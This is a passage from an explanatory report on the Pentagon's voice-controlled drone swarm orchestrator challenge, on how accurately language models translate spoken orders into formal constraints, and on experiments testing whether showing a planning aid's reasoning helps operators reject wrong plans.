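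Earlier Navy trials were much less demanding. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), one used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres and another used choreographed movements. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants operators to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language rather than click through menus. Constraints, timing and priorities correspond fairly directly to hard limits, time windows and weights. A desired effect is harder to convert because the software has to work out which tasks would produce it.

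Some of the sample commands are much harder to interpret than others. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes two from the guidance for companies. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" describes a formation and leaves little to interpret. Under the second, the vehicles hold position, save battery and wait for orders unless a threat crosses a named line, so the software needs a definition of a threat. Strachan, in *Team Players*, quotes a third: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." The software must treat "avoid" as either a hard limit or a preference, and in the jetty example that choice could determine whether any plan survives.

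AI Spectrum India also describes a requirement that submitted software map spoken input to a universal command format, choose actions from "platform playbooks" and keep logs for review. The playbooks resemble the prepared plays in IMPACT and would limit the orders that a mistranslation could produce. The logs would help investigators determine whether a mistake came from the speaker, the translator or the planner.

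Companies must complete a series of increasingly difficult sprints to stay in the competition. The guidance required them to be ready for the first tests within ten days of selection, with the later stages following over six months. According to DroneDJ (2026), there are five phases, beginning with software alone and ending with live demonstrations. Later phases include "target-related awareness and sharing" and, eventually, "launch to termination", so a misunderstood word has much more serious consequences at the end of the competition than at the beginning.

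The competitors differ in how much they want their technology to do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contribution would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority. SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working together on the whole project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal. Google withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, although its submission had been successful, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

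The Decoder also reports that several defence officials want to limit generative AI to translating commands, not controlling the drones' behaviour. This limit would not reduce the effect of a translation error. If the model drops "avoid radar exposure", even a perfectly reliable planner will send the vehicles along the wrong route.

On 19 November 2026, the department announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America reports that the evaluation focused on whether the software could scale and work with any make of vehicle. Under the six-month schedule, the challenge was due to end in the summer, but in November the department still described it as unfinished. No results had appeared by early December. Max Strasiser, who spoke for the programme in the announcement, is chief operating officer of Project Agincourt. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term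 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its leaders have also set near-term deadlines for establishing the proposed command.

### How accurately language models translate instructions

Until the Orchestrator's results appear, the evidence comes from research systems, most of them civilian. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) defines accuracy as the probability that a translation is equivalent to what the user intended. This is much stricter than requiring valid output, since a translation can be valid in the formal language and still specify something the user did not intend.

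Chae and colleagues counted both kinds of failure. Their 150 commands ranged from direct wording to sentences with corrections, distractions or indirect requests. Four language models, each small enough to run on a desktop computer, converted the commands into destinations, zones, costs and timed or conditional rules. A separate program then accepted or rejected each translation. The researchers also tested a simple keyword parser for comparison.

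| Translator | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword parser | 44 | 101 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 107 | 20 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 10 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 141 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 142 | 3 | 5 |

A rejected command causes a delay, but a wrong translation that passes the check can send a robot on the wrong mission. About 2% of the accepted translations were wrong for the best model, and about 16% for the worst. Of the 40 wrong translations accepted across the four models, six omitted a keep-out zone or a rule about avoiding people that was in the command. In the inlet, the equivalent would be a plan that reached the right boat but omitted the secrecy restriction. The researchers wrote the commands, prompts and reference answers themselves, so error rates could be higher with orders written by other people.

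*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a more military test. The "Internet of Battlefield Things" means networked military devices. The study tested four small models on ten mission commands, which covered unknown vehicles, several events at once, recovery from problems and missions restricted by policy. Under its hybrid scoring, Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten, while Qwen-2.5-7B failed every command in three of the five categories. Some of the models' decisions looked reasonable but did not meet the operational requirements. Each command is worth ten percentage points of a model's score, so the test is too small to rank the models with any confidence.

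*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) tested models on extracting details that a drone mission might also need, such as places and times, from 300 everyday service dialogues. Accuracy rose with size across one family of models, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, so it is hard to conclude from this test that smaller models are better.

Whether an instruction is translated correctly can depend as much on the instruction as on the model. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six models on translating 15 requirements into temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and time. The models translated two requirements correctly on every attempt, but another on only 17% of attempts. Only two of the six models ever translated that one correctly, even with five attempts each. Running the same model again is therefore a weak safeguard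 against mistranslating a difficult requirement.

Training for the task can also help. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), a very small model given only a prompt exactly matched the correct drone rule 45.2% of the time, while a larger model trained for the task did so 94.8% of the time. The strongest commercial models might do better than any of these, but the Orchestrator may eventually have to run without cloud access, which would favour smaller models.

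A model that scores high on such tests may still handle a commander's intent poorly. Chae and colleagues could mark an answer right or wrong because each command had a reference translation, but the officer who breaks secrecy to save a drowning crew is acting on something the order does not contain.

### Checking a translation before execution

Software can catch some errors without human help. *CommandSwarm* (2026) describes a system that turns commands into behaviour trees, which are structured instructions for what each robot does and when. The system checks for incomplete trees and unsupported actions, because a tree can look plausible and still be impossible to run. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), which tested six language models on four drone missions, also concludes that a language model needs separate software around it to handle execution.

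An automatic check cannot restore a requirement that the translator has dropped. Chae and colleagues gave their models 100 contradictory instructions, such as to pass through a zone and also stay out of it. The weakest model recognised only 45. The checking program rejected most of the rest, so the system refused between 96 and 100 of the instructions, depending on the model. But if a model silently drops one half of a contradiction, the other half looks like a consistent order.

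Catching omissions therefore usually requires someone who knows what the order was meant to achieve. Soldiers often repeat an order in their own words before carrying it out, and Aldridge and colleagues had participants do so before the robot mission. A rescue-drone system in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) includes a similar check. The operator sees a short summary of the plan and can read the model's reasoning and the code the drones will run. Nothing starts until the operator confirms. If the operator objects, for instance because of a sudden gust missing from the model's input, the objection becomes a high-priority constraint on the next plan.

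A read-back works only if the software produces it from the translated instructions. If the software paraphrases the operator's original sentence instead, the read-back will repeat "undetected" even when the plan contains no limit on detection. The operator also has to notice that something is missing, which is harder than spotting something wrong. Showing each phrase of the order beside the rule it produced would leave a visible gap wherever a phrase produced no rule.

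Some ambiguities are best resolved by asking the user. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, the goal is a translator that never asks for clarification, which makes sense when a control system has to respond quickly. But for "avoid radar exposure", one question about whether any exposure is acceptable could prevent the wrong choice between a weight and a hard limit.

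The operator can also check the plan in stages. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), the operator can correct the labels on the map, then the division of the mission into tasks, and finally the assignment of tasks to vehicles. If the software has labelled a jetty as a bridge, correcting the label at the first stage keeps the error out of every later plan. The map is worth checking because software simplifies it for the language model. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) acknowledges that its own system loses information when it builds maps. The drawback is that the operator has three things to review instead of one.

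Other displays show the goal alongside the plan. Barnes and colleagues describe an IMPACT display that compares each option with the priorities the operator entered, such as timeliness. This helps the operator choose between plans, but the comparison is only as good as those priorities. If the operator set detection at 0.3 by mistake, the aircraft will still appear to fit the intent.

Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Team Cognition*, propose a broader display called Goal Terrain. It would show goals and sub-goals, which of them depend on others, available resources, and limits such as time. It would also record what the planners expected, such as the weather or the absence of enemy forces, and highlight where events differed.

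In their example, a soldier, two ground robots and an aircraft have to clear a suspicious package from a road before a convoy arrives. The soldier has to stay at a safe distance, and the aircraft can watch for enemy fighters or search for a remote detonator, but not both. If the team finds several packages, the display would show the effect on the convoy and suggest alternatives, such as sending more help, slowing the convoy or diverting it. The display would thus show which goal new intelligence affects, and not only a changed number in a formula.

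Carraway and colleagues present Goal Terrain as a concept with a rough drawing and leave testing to future work. Goal Terrain would depend on the goals and constraints people had entered. If nobody had entered secrecy as either one, an aircraft flying low over the inlet would appear to be following the plan.

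## What showing the software's reasoning does when it lacks information

When an operator has an order that the planning aid doesn't have, a display that explains the aid's recommendation gives the operator more to check against that order. Researchers use the term transparency for how fully a display shows the aid's goals, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. Experiments with simulated unmanned vehicles suggest that transparency can help people reject wrong plans, but in one experiment a single extra detail removed most of the benefit.

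### The levels of the SAT model

Much of the military research uses the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It adapts Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. For example, a fighter pilot sees three enemy aircraft, infers their aims from their positions, and judges whether they are likely to attack.

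The SAT model applies the same three steps to what an operator needs to know about the software. Level 1 covers its current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers its predictions, their uncertainty and the chance of success. Some experimenters treat uncertainty separately because it can affect operators differently from a prediction.

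For the fishing boat in the inlet, a display might look like this:

| Level | What the operator would see |
|---|---|
| **1. Goals and actions** | Goal: inspect the boat. Plan A (recommended): propeller aircraft, low pass. Plan B: quadcopter, hover at a distance. |
| **2. Reasoning** | Criteria: arrival time, picture quality, fuel. Plan A is better on arrival time and picture quality. Both routes avoid closed airspace. |
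| **3. Predictions** | Plan A arrives in four minutes and gives a clear picture. Plan B arrives in nine minutes and gives a less detailed one. |
| **3. Uncertainty** | The boat may leave before the quadcopter arrives. Plan B assumes that it stays. |

None of these entries mentions the order that the crew must not learn of the surveillance. An operator who remembers the order might reject plan A at level 1, because that level already shows the low pass. But the operator might instead assume that the software has taken noise into account and found that the crew won't hear the aircraft. The list of criteria at level 2 makes that assumption much less plausible. The predictions and uncertainty at level 3 could have the opposite effect, since both make plan A look better.

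Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on one another, the SAT levels are separate types of information that a designer can combine as needed. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. In a review for Australia's defence science agency, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) points out that nobody had tested this suggestion. Following this suggestion in the inlet would remove the list of criteria, the part of the display most likely to show that the software had ignored secrecy.

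Chen and colleagues want operators' trust in the software to match its reliability, so that operators accept right plans and reject wrong ones. The model's purpose is therefore not to increase trust, and Chen and colleagues expect trust to fall if a display reveals that a planning aid is unreliable.

### An experiment with commander's intent and intelligence

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested this idea with plans that were wrong because the software lacked outside information. College students played an operator directing a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. The experiment supported the development of IMPACT, the play-based control station, but used a simpler simulated planning aid.

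For every mission, the aid recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. Each participant completed 24 missions in three blocks of eight, with a different level of transparency in each block. In three missions per block, nine in total, plan A was wrong because of information the software lacked, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

Participants received four messages before each mission objective, only two of which were relevant. The messages could be patrol reports, vehicle updates or intelligence from the commander. Participants then had to choose a plan by weighing the messages against the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities.

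The least transparent display showed only the basic plan, such as a boat searching a sector. The next one added the aid's reasons in a text box and a pie chart, whose wedge sizes and colours represented factors such as speed and coverage. The most transparent display also marked uncertainty with see-through wedges and vehicle icons, and with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

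Bhaskara's review gives the rates at which participants accepted right plans and rejected wrong ones. The last two columns below are calculated from those rates.

| Display | Hits | Correct rejections | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan only** | 76% | 55% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| **Plan and reasons** | 87% | 67% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| **Plan, reasons and uncertainty** | 89% | 81% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

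The calculation uses the hit rate H and the misuse rate F, which is the share of wrong plans that participants accepted:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means someone accepts wrong plans as often as right ones. A negative c means they lean towards accepting. These values are approximate because they come from group averages, not from each participant's decisions.

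When the aid showed its reasons, participants accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones. Showing its uncertainty as well raised the rejection rate for wrong plans by another 14 percentage points, while the two-point rise in acceptance of right plans was not significant. Participants became better at telling right plans from wrong ones, and also a little less inclined to accept plans overall. Greater suspicion of the aid alone would have led them to reject more right plans too.

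In a block of eight missions, someone who accepted every recommendation would decide correctly five times. Participants who saw only the plan averaged about 5.5 correct decisions, so the messages alone helped them very little. The average rose to about 6.4 when the display also gave the software's reasons, and to about 6.9 when it added uncertainty. Even with the fullest display, participants accepted about one wrong plan in five.

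Mercado and colleagues found that workload and response time didn't increase as transparency rose. Participants trusted the aid's ability to suggest and make decisions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone. Their trust in how it analysed information didn't change, which the researchers had expected because the information behind its recommendations was always accurate. In real missions, an explanation could contain an outdated position or a wrong wind speed.

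The result for correct rejections is directly relevant to missing outside information, but each participant saw only three wrong plans per display, so one decision could change a participant's rate by 33 percentage points. It is also hard to say which addition to the fullest display helped most, because that display showed predictions as well as uncertainty, according to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*.

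### A follow-up and the wording of advice

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, ran a similar base-defence task with 53 students. They moved most of the explanation from the map to an area below it. A panel used sliding bars to compare the plans on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The fullest display also showed the assumptions behind a plan. In a search for a missing man, for example, it listed the length of the search as uncertain and included the sentence "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly."

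Such a statement is more useful than a general warning that the plan is uncertain. If a patrol has just reported that the man is hiding, the operator can see which part of the plan the report undermines. But the display can only list assumptions that the software represents, so an aid that doesn't model secrecy wouldn't list "the crew may hear us".

Participants made more correct decisions in total with the more transparent displays. Their reported workload did not rise significantly, but they took a few seconds longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. This delay matters little when the quadcopter needs nine minutes to arrive, but it adds up if the operator has to review a new plan every 30 seconds.

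The rise in total correct decisions doesn't establish that participants caught significantly more wrong plans. With five right plans and three wrong ones per block, accepting 90% of the right plans instead of 70% adds one correct decision, even if correct rejections stay the same. Stowers and colleagues also report better calibrated trust, but that measure also combines accepting right plans with rejecting wrong ones. The follow-up is therefore stronger evidence for transparency in general than for a rise in correct rejections. The experiment by Mercado and colleagues remains the better evidence for that rise.

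Accounts of the follow-up also differ on what participants saw. Stowers and colleagues describe a display with basic information, one with added reasons, and one with added uncertainty. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe reasons in all three displays, with predictions added in the second and uncertainty in the third. If the first account is right, the experiment tests whether reasons help, but if the second is right, it tests only what predictions and uncertainty add to them.

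People may also dislike information that helps them. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn that showing uncertainty could reduce usability and trust, although transparency overall had a positive effect on both. Designers who choose a display based on operators' preferences might therefore remove the uncertainty information, even if it helps operators decide.

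*Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming* (Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues, 2017) found that wording an aid's advice critically improved people's perception of the aid and their trust in it at every level of transparency. The effect was strongest when the display explained little. When people see little of the aid's reasoning, they may judge the aid more by its tone, which may have nothing to do with whether the plan is right.

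### The RoboLeader convoy experiments

Two experiments with RoboLeader, a planning aid for convoys, gave less encouraging results for transparency. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), participants guided a crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft through a simulated environment. RoboLeader suggested detours around possible trouble, and participants either accepted the new route or kept the original. Icons on the map showed possible events, and messages from a commander confirmed or ruled out activity in the area.

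Sixty people took part in the first experiment, each using one of three displays. They completed three missions of about half an hour each. RoboLeader suggested six detours per mission, two of them wrong. Participants also had to answer messages and watch for armed people. The commander's messages and the map gave them enough information to choose the right route without RoboLeader's advice, but no information about conditions on the suggested detour.

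One group saw only "Change to convoy path recommended". A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third group saw all of this and also how long ago RoboLeader had received the report, such as one hour.

| Display | Wrong detours accepted, out of 6 | Right detours rejected, out of 12 | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation only** | 3.25 | 0.80 | 58.55 |
| **Recommendation and reason** | 1.14 | 1.05 | 54.40 |
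| **Recommendation, reason and age of report** | 2.65 | 0.80 | 61.60 |

Wright measured complacency, the tendency to follow advice without checking it properly, by counting the wrong detours participants accepted. Participants who weren't shown RoboLeader's reason for a detour accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Those who were shown it accepted about a fifth, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how many right detours they rejected. Participants could use the reason to decide what to check. If RoboLeader recommended a detour because of fog, they could check whether the commander had ruled it out.

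Adding the age of the report removed most of this improvement. The designers meant the age to encourage participants to question the information, but its significance was ambiguous, since fog can clear within an hour or last all day. Participants also had to work out whether the commander's message was newer than RoboLeader's report, and many apparently accepted the advice instead.

This result complicates the earlier suggestion that a display should mark a changed figure with the time and source of the report. An operator who reads "report received one hour ago" must still decide whether the lookout is near the jetty. It might be more useful to show that a newer report contradicts the old one, or that nobody has confirmed the old one since. The RoboLeader research did not test either version.

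Participants who saw the reason but not the age of the report trusted RoboLeader significantly less and found it less usable than those who saw both, but they accepted far fewer wrong detours. A survey measuring only whether operators trusted and liked the system would have favoured one of the displays that led to more mistakes.

In the second experiment, participants received information about both the original route and the detour, and showing them RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on complacency. The ambiguous report age again seemed to encourage complacency, as participants performed worse and made decisions faster. Participants could probably compare the routes themselves, so they learned less from the reasons.

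Wright also compared the two experiments and found that people with more information about the surroundings rejected more of RoboLeader's recommendations at every level of transparency, although they reported lower trust and usability. But when RoboLeader gave a reason without the age of the report, the extra information made no difference to complacency. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, conclude that giving operators more information may reduce some of the harm from a poorly designed explanation.

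Individual differences mattered more in the second experiment. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that, when RoboLeader gave reasons, people who rated themselves less prone to complacency performed better than those who rated themselves more prone to it. The explanations seemed to hurt the more complacent people more than they helped anyone else. A display that improves a group's average performance could therefore worsen some operators' performance.

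Results on workload were also mixed. Overall questionnaire scores did not rise with transparency, but Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload*, found that physiological measures were inconsistent with these scores. The ambiguous information also increased effort on one part of the questionnaire, so an unchanged overall score does not prove that an extra line on the screen adds nothing to the operator's workload.

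These experiments conflict less with the one by Mercado and colleagues than they first appear to. Its fog statement linked the uncertainty to speed, a criterion participants already had to consider. RoboLeader gave a number, and participants had to work out why it mattered. This difference may explain why more information helped in one experiment and hurt in the other, though no experiment has compared the two types of message on the same task.

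### How an explanation can expose missing information

A display can show which facts and criteria went into the plan, so that the operator can look for what is absent or wrong. Barnes and colleagues describe this as comparing the software's picture of the world with the operator's own. The display cannot show an order that the software does not have.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give an example in which a plan depends on three constraints, x, y and z. The operator knows from an intelligence report that z no longer matters and tells the software to ignore it. Without the software's explanation, the operator might not realise that z was making the plan worse. Suppose an aircraft takes a long route to the inlet to avoid a firing range. If the display gives that reason, an operator who knows that firing has stopped can ask for the direct route.

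The secrecy order is harder to catch because the screen shows no incorrect reason. The operator has to start with the order and check whether any of the criteria reflects it. The gap is fairly easy to see in a short list like "arrival time, picture quality, fuel", but it would be much harder to find in a long paragraph about the aircraft's strengths, particularly while other messages were arriving.

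The list of criteria also has to be complete. If the display shows only the two most important criteria and secrecy is not one of them, the operator can't tell whether the software ignored secrecy or gave it a small weight. One research display for a robot carrying supplies with an infantry squad showed only the main reason for the robot's current action, such as saving time. That suits a soldier who needs to understand the robot at a glance, but it is less useful for checking what a plan has left out.

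A vague label can also hide a gap in the software's information. If the display for plan A includes "risk: low", the designer may mean the risk of losing the aircraft, while the operator takes it to include the risk that the crew will notice. The explanation would then make the wrong plan more convincing. The label "risk to aircraft: low" avoids this mistake and takes up little more space.

Confidence figures also need careful labels. An aid might correctly calculate a 95% chance that the propeller aircraft will get a clear picture, but this figure doesn't account for the chance that headquarters has forbidden a low pass. If the display labels it "95% chance of mission success", the operator may reasonably think it covers both.

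No explanation will help an operator who has not read the order or has forgotten it. Chen and colleagues distinguish reliance, which depends on how many sources an operator uses, from compliance, which means following the aid's advice. An operator who looks only at the planning aid relies on it heavily, even if they often reject its plans. Operators need other sources to notice what information the aid lacks, so a display too detailed to leave time for reading messages could make them more likely to miss it.

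The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Mercado and colleagues recorded which plan people chose, but their choices don't show whether they noticed a missing criterion or just became more cautious about that plan. Bhaskara found that only one of five early studies of transparency measured situation awareness, and none tested whether operators had a more accurate understanding of how the software worked.

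The study that measured situation awareness used the supply robot. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its actions better when the display showed predictions as well as reasons. Also showing uncertainty brought no further improvement. The results support the idea that transparency helps people understand software, but participants were monitoring a robot and did not have to reject a plan that conflicted with an order.

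An operator who notices that the software lacks information needs a way to supply it, so Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues propose extending the SAT model so that information also flows from the operator to the software. They suggest adding a chat box to the simulated planning aid. The chat box would require either a trained operator or software that understands ordinary language well.

### From the laboratory to a real mission

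The planning experiments used college students, who may read a display differently from trained personnel. An experienced operator might recognise immediately that a propeller aircraft would alert the crew, and so gain less from an explanation, but might also be more willing to question the software. The student results cannot show which effect would be larger.

Participants in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues also had only two options, so those who rejected plan A took plan B. On a real mission, the operator may have to find an alternative, and explanations that help people reject a plan do not necessarily help them build a better one.

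The messages made outside information unusually easy to use because participants received them shortly before the decision and knew they might matter. A real operator might have heard about the boarding party hours earlier, or might have to find the order among dozens of unrelated messages. Bhaskara notes that researchers had not yet tested whether time pressure or extra work would weaken the benefits of transparency.

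The planning aids were also wrong unusually often, in 37.5% of missions in the study by Mercado and colleagues and in a third of RoboLeader's suggestions. Participants therefore had good reason to expect errors and frequent practice at finding them. If a real planning aid were wrong once in a hundred missions, operators might stop looking for mistakes, even with the same display.

The aid's error rate also affects whether checking its plans reduces total mistakes. With the fullest display, participants rejected 11% of right plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same and the aid were wrong in 5% of missions, an operator would make about 11 wrong decisions in 100, compared with five for someone who accepted every plan. At these rates, checking reduces total mistakes only when the aid is wrong more than about 12% of the time.

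Checking can still be worthwhile, because some mistakes may do much more harm than others. The operator in this calculation would catch about four of the five wrong plans. In the inlet, wrongly choosing the quadcopter loses five minutes, while wrongly choosing the propeller aircraft could ruin the boarding operation. A fair test of a display would account for these consequences as well as the number of correct decisions.

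Barnes and colleagues point out that the SAT experiments treated each decision as "a frozen slice of time", unaffected by earlier ones. Participants did not have to deal with the consequences of a plan they had approved or revise it as events changed.

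## Why operators accept wrong advice and reject right advice

In the planning experiment by Mercado and colleagues, students who saw more of the software's reasoning accepted more right plans and rejected more wrong ones. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a longer series of experiments on a similar choice, and they have reliably reproduced only the increase in right plans accepted. Their participants reject about as many wrong plans with an explanation as without one. The explanation improves participants' judgement but also makes them more likely to agree, and a single accuracy score cannot separate the two effects.

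### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory measures an operator's judgement (sensitivity, d′) separately from their readiness to agree (bias, c), using the formulas in the previous section. A higher d′ means better judgement, and a more negative c means greater readiness to agree.

In an invented case, a planning aid recommends 100 plans, of which 75 are right. The operator accepts 85% of the right plans and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. After the designers add an explanation to the display, the operator accepts 92% of the right plans and still rejects 60% of the wrong ones.

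| | Before the explanation | With the explanation | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right plans accepted, out of 75** | 64 | 69 | 75 |
| **Wrong plans accepted, out of 25** | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| **Correct decisions, out of 100** | 79 | 84 | 75 |
| **Sensitivity (d′)** | 1.29 | 1.66 | – |
| **Bias (c)** | −0.39 | −0.58 | – |

With the explanation, the operator makes five more correct decisions and has higher sensitivity (d′), but still lets the same ten wrong plans go ahead. Anyone who looked only at the total number of correct decisions, or only at d′, might conclude that the operator had become better at stopping bad plans. Before the explanation, the operator makes only four more correct decisions than blind agreement would, because the operator stops 15 wrong plans but also rejects 11 right ones.

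In this example, the operator became better at telling right plans from wrong ones but also readier to agree. The two changes cancelled out for wrong plans, so the operator accepted more right plans but rejected no more wrong ones. If d′ had risen to 1.66 while c stayed at −0.39, the operator would have accepted 89% of the right plans and rejected 67% of the wrong ones. About eight wrong plans would have gone ahead instead of ten, and the total number of correct decisions would have been 83 instead of 84.

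Leaning towards agreement is not a fault in itself. An operator who wants as many correct decisions as possible should favour an aid that is usually right. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the best bias for that purpose is:

c* = ln(share of wrong plans ÷ share of right plans) ÷ d′

With 25% wrong plans and a d′ of 1.66, c* is −0.66. The operator in the example has a c of −0.58, so they agree a little too rarely. A negative c therefore doesn't prove automation bias. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition of this bias as using the aid's answer "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Two operators who make the same decisions get the same c, even if one checks every plan and the other checks none.

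### Choosing between two vehicles

In the Australian task, a participant decides which of two unmanned vehicles to send to a search area. Each vehicle has figures for arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower is better for all three. The screen shows the weight of each figure for that mission. With weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, the participant can compare the vehicles on one figure, but with 45%, 45% and 10% they have to combine two. Map symbols mark conditions such as rain and show which figure each one changes and by how much. A condition affects a vehicle only if it lies on that vehicle's route.

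A planning aid called the Recommender works from the same information and proposes one vehicle as plan A and the other as plan B. The simpler of two displays shows only how heavily the aid weights each figure. The fuller display also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each figure and shows the aid's calculation as bar graphs. Symbols above the bars show which conditions the aid included and how much it added or subtracted for each. A green outline marks the vehicle with the better score.

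Suppose rain on the boat's route adds ten minutes and the aid leaves it out. A participant can spot the omission by comparing the map, which shows the rain, with the fuller display, which has no rain symbol above the boat's time bar. But the same display may also outline the boat in green and label it "better", endorsing the wrong vehicle.

Participants also had to judge whether an error mattered. In a tenth of the missions where the aid's advice was right, the aid made an error too small to change its recommendation, so anyone who rejected every plan with a visible error would have rejected some correct ones.

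In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had 131 students each complete 200 missions, 100 with each display. The aid was right 75% of the time, and participants had up to 25 seconds to decide. After each mission they learned whether the aid had been right. About half also saw a label giving the aid's confidence in its advice.

| | Simpler display | Fuller display | Simpler display and confidence | Fuller display and confidence |
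|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hits** | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| **Correct rejections** | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| **Sensitivity (d′)** | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| **Bias (c)** | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| **Time per correct decision** | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |

With the fuller display, participants accepted more right plans, decided faster, reported less workload, and rated the aid higher for trust and usability. In 100 missions, the average participant made between 86 and 87 correct decisions with the fuller display, compared with about 82 or 83 with the simpler one. But the number of wrong plans they accepted hardly changed, at about seven of 25 with either display.

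These rates are much more precise than those from Mercado and colleagues, whose participants saw only three wrong plans per display. The two systems also made different kinds of errors. Mercado's planning aid lacked information that participants had just read in a message, while the Recommender mishandled conditions marked on the map. Someone who has read that the commander wants secrecy can check the plan against that one fact, whereas a participant in the Australian task has to check several numbers for an error that usually isn't there. This may explain why transparency raised correct rejections in one experiment and not in the other, although nobody has tested both kinds of error on the same task.

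Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues pooled the group's six experiments comparing the two displays. On average, the fuller display raised hits and sensitivity, made participants more inclined to agree with the advice, and left correct rejections unchanged. One of the six, reported by Tatasciore and Loft in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, put participants under time pressure. Research on other tasks has had similar results. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and also made people depend more on automation.

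Transparency had a worse effect in an experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021), who also studied people managing several unmanned vehicles. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, they found that greater transparency reduced correct rejections and sensitivity and increased automation bias. In the invented case, a similar pattern would appear if hits rose from 85% to 87% while correct rejections fell from 60% to 50%. Sensitivity would drop from 1.29 to 1.13, and 12 or 13 wrong plans would go ahead instead of ten. Total correct decisions would fall by only one, from 79 to 78, so the problem would barely show in the overall score.

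The pooled analysis apparently excludes this experiment, since all four of the earlier experiments in the pool showed higher sensitivity. The Australian work therefore suggests that explaining the advice usually doesn't help people catch this kind of error, and has at least once made them worse at it.

### Telling operators how confident the aid is

A confidence label could help by telling operators when to check more carefully. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers labelled the aid either "highly" or "somewhat" confident and told participants that these meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate, as the aid was right in 45 of the 50 high-confidence missions and 30 of the 50 lower-confidence missions in each block of 100.

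With the fuller display, participants were more likely to accept a plan, right or wrong, when the label showed high confidence. They rejected 75% of wrong plans when the label showed moderate confidence, but only 67% when it showed high confidence. They accepted 89% of right plans at moderate confidence and 93% at high confidence. Correct decisions took about 12 seconds at moderate confidence and about 10 at high confidence.

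The label changed how readily participants agreed with the aid, but it did not make them better at telling right plans from wrong ones. When the aid was less confident, they caught more errors but also rejected more right plans, and they missed more errors the rest of the time. Over a whole block with the fuller display, participants who saw the label accepted about as many wrong plans as those who didn't. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to check the bar graphs at the right moment, but the label had much the same effect with either display.

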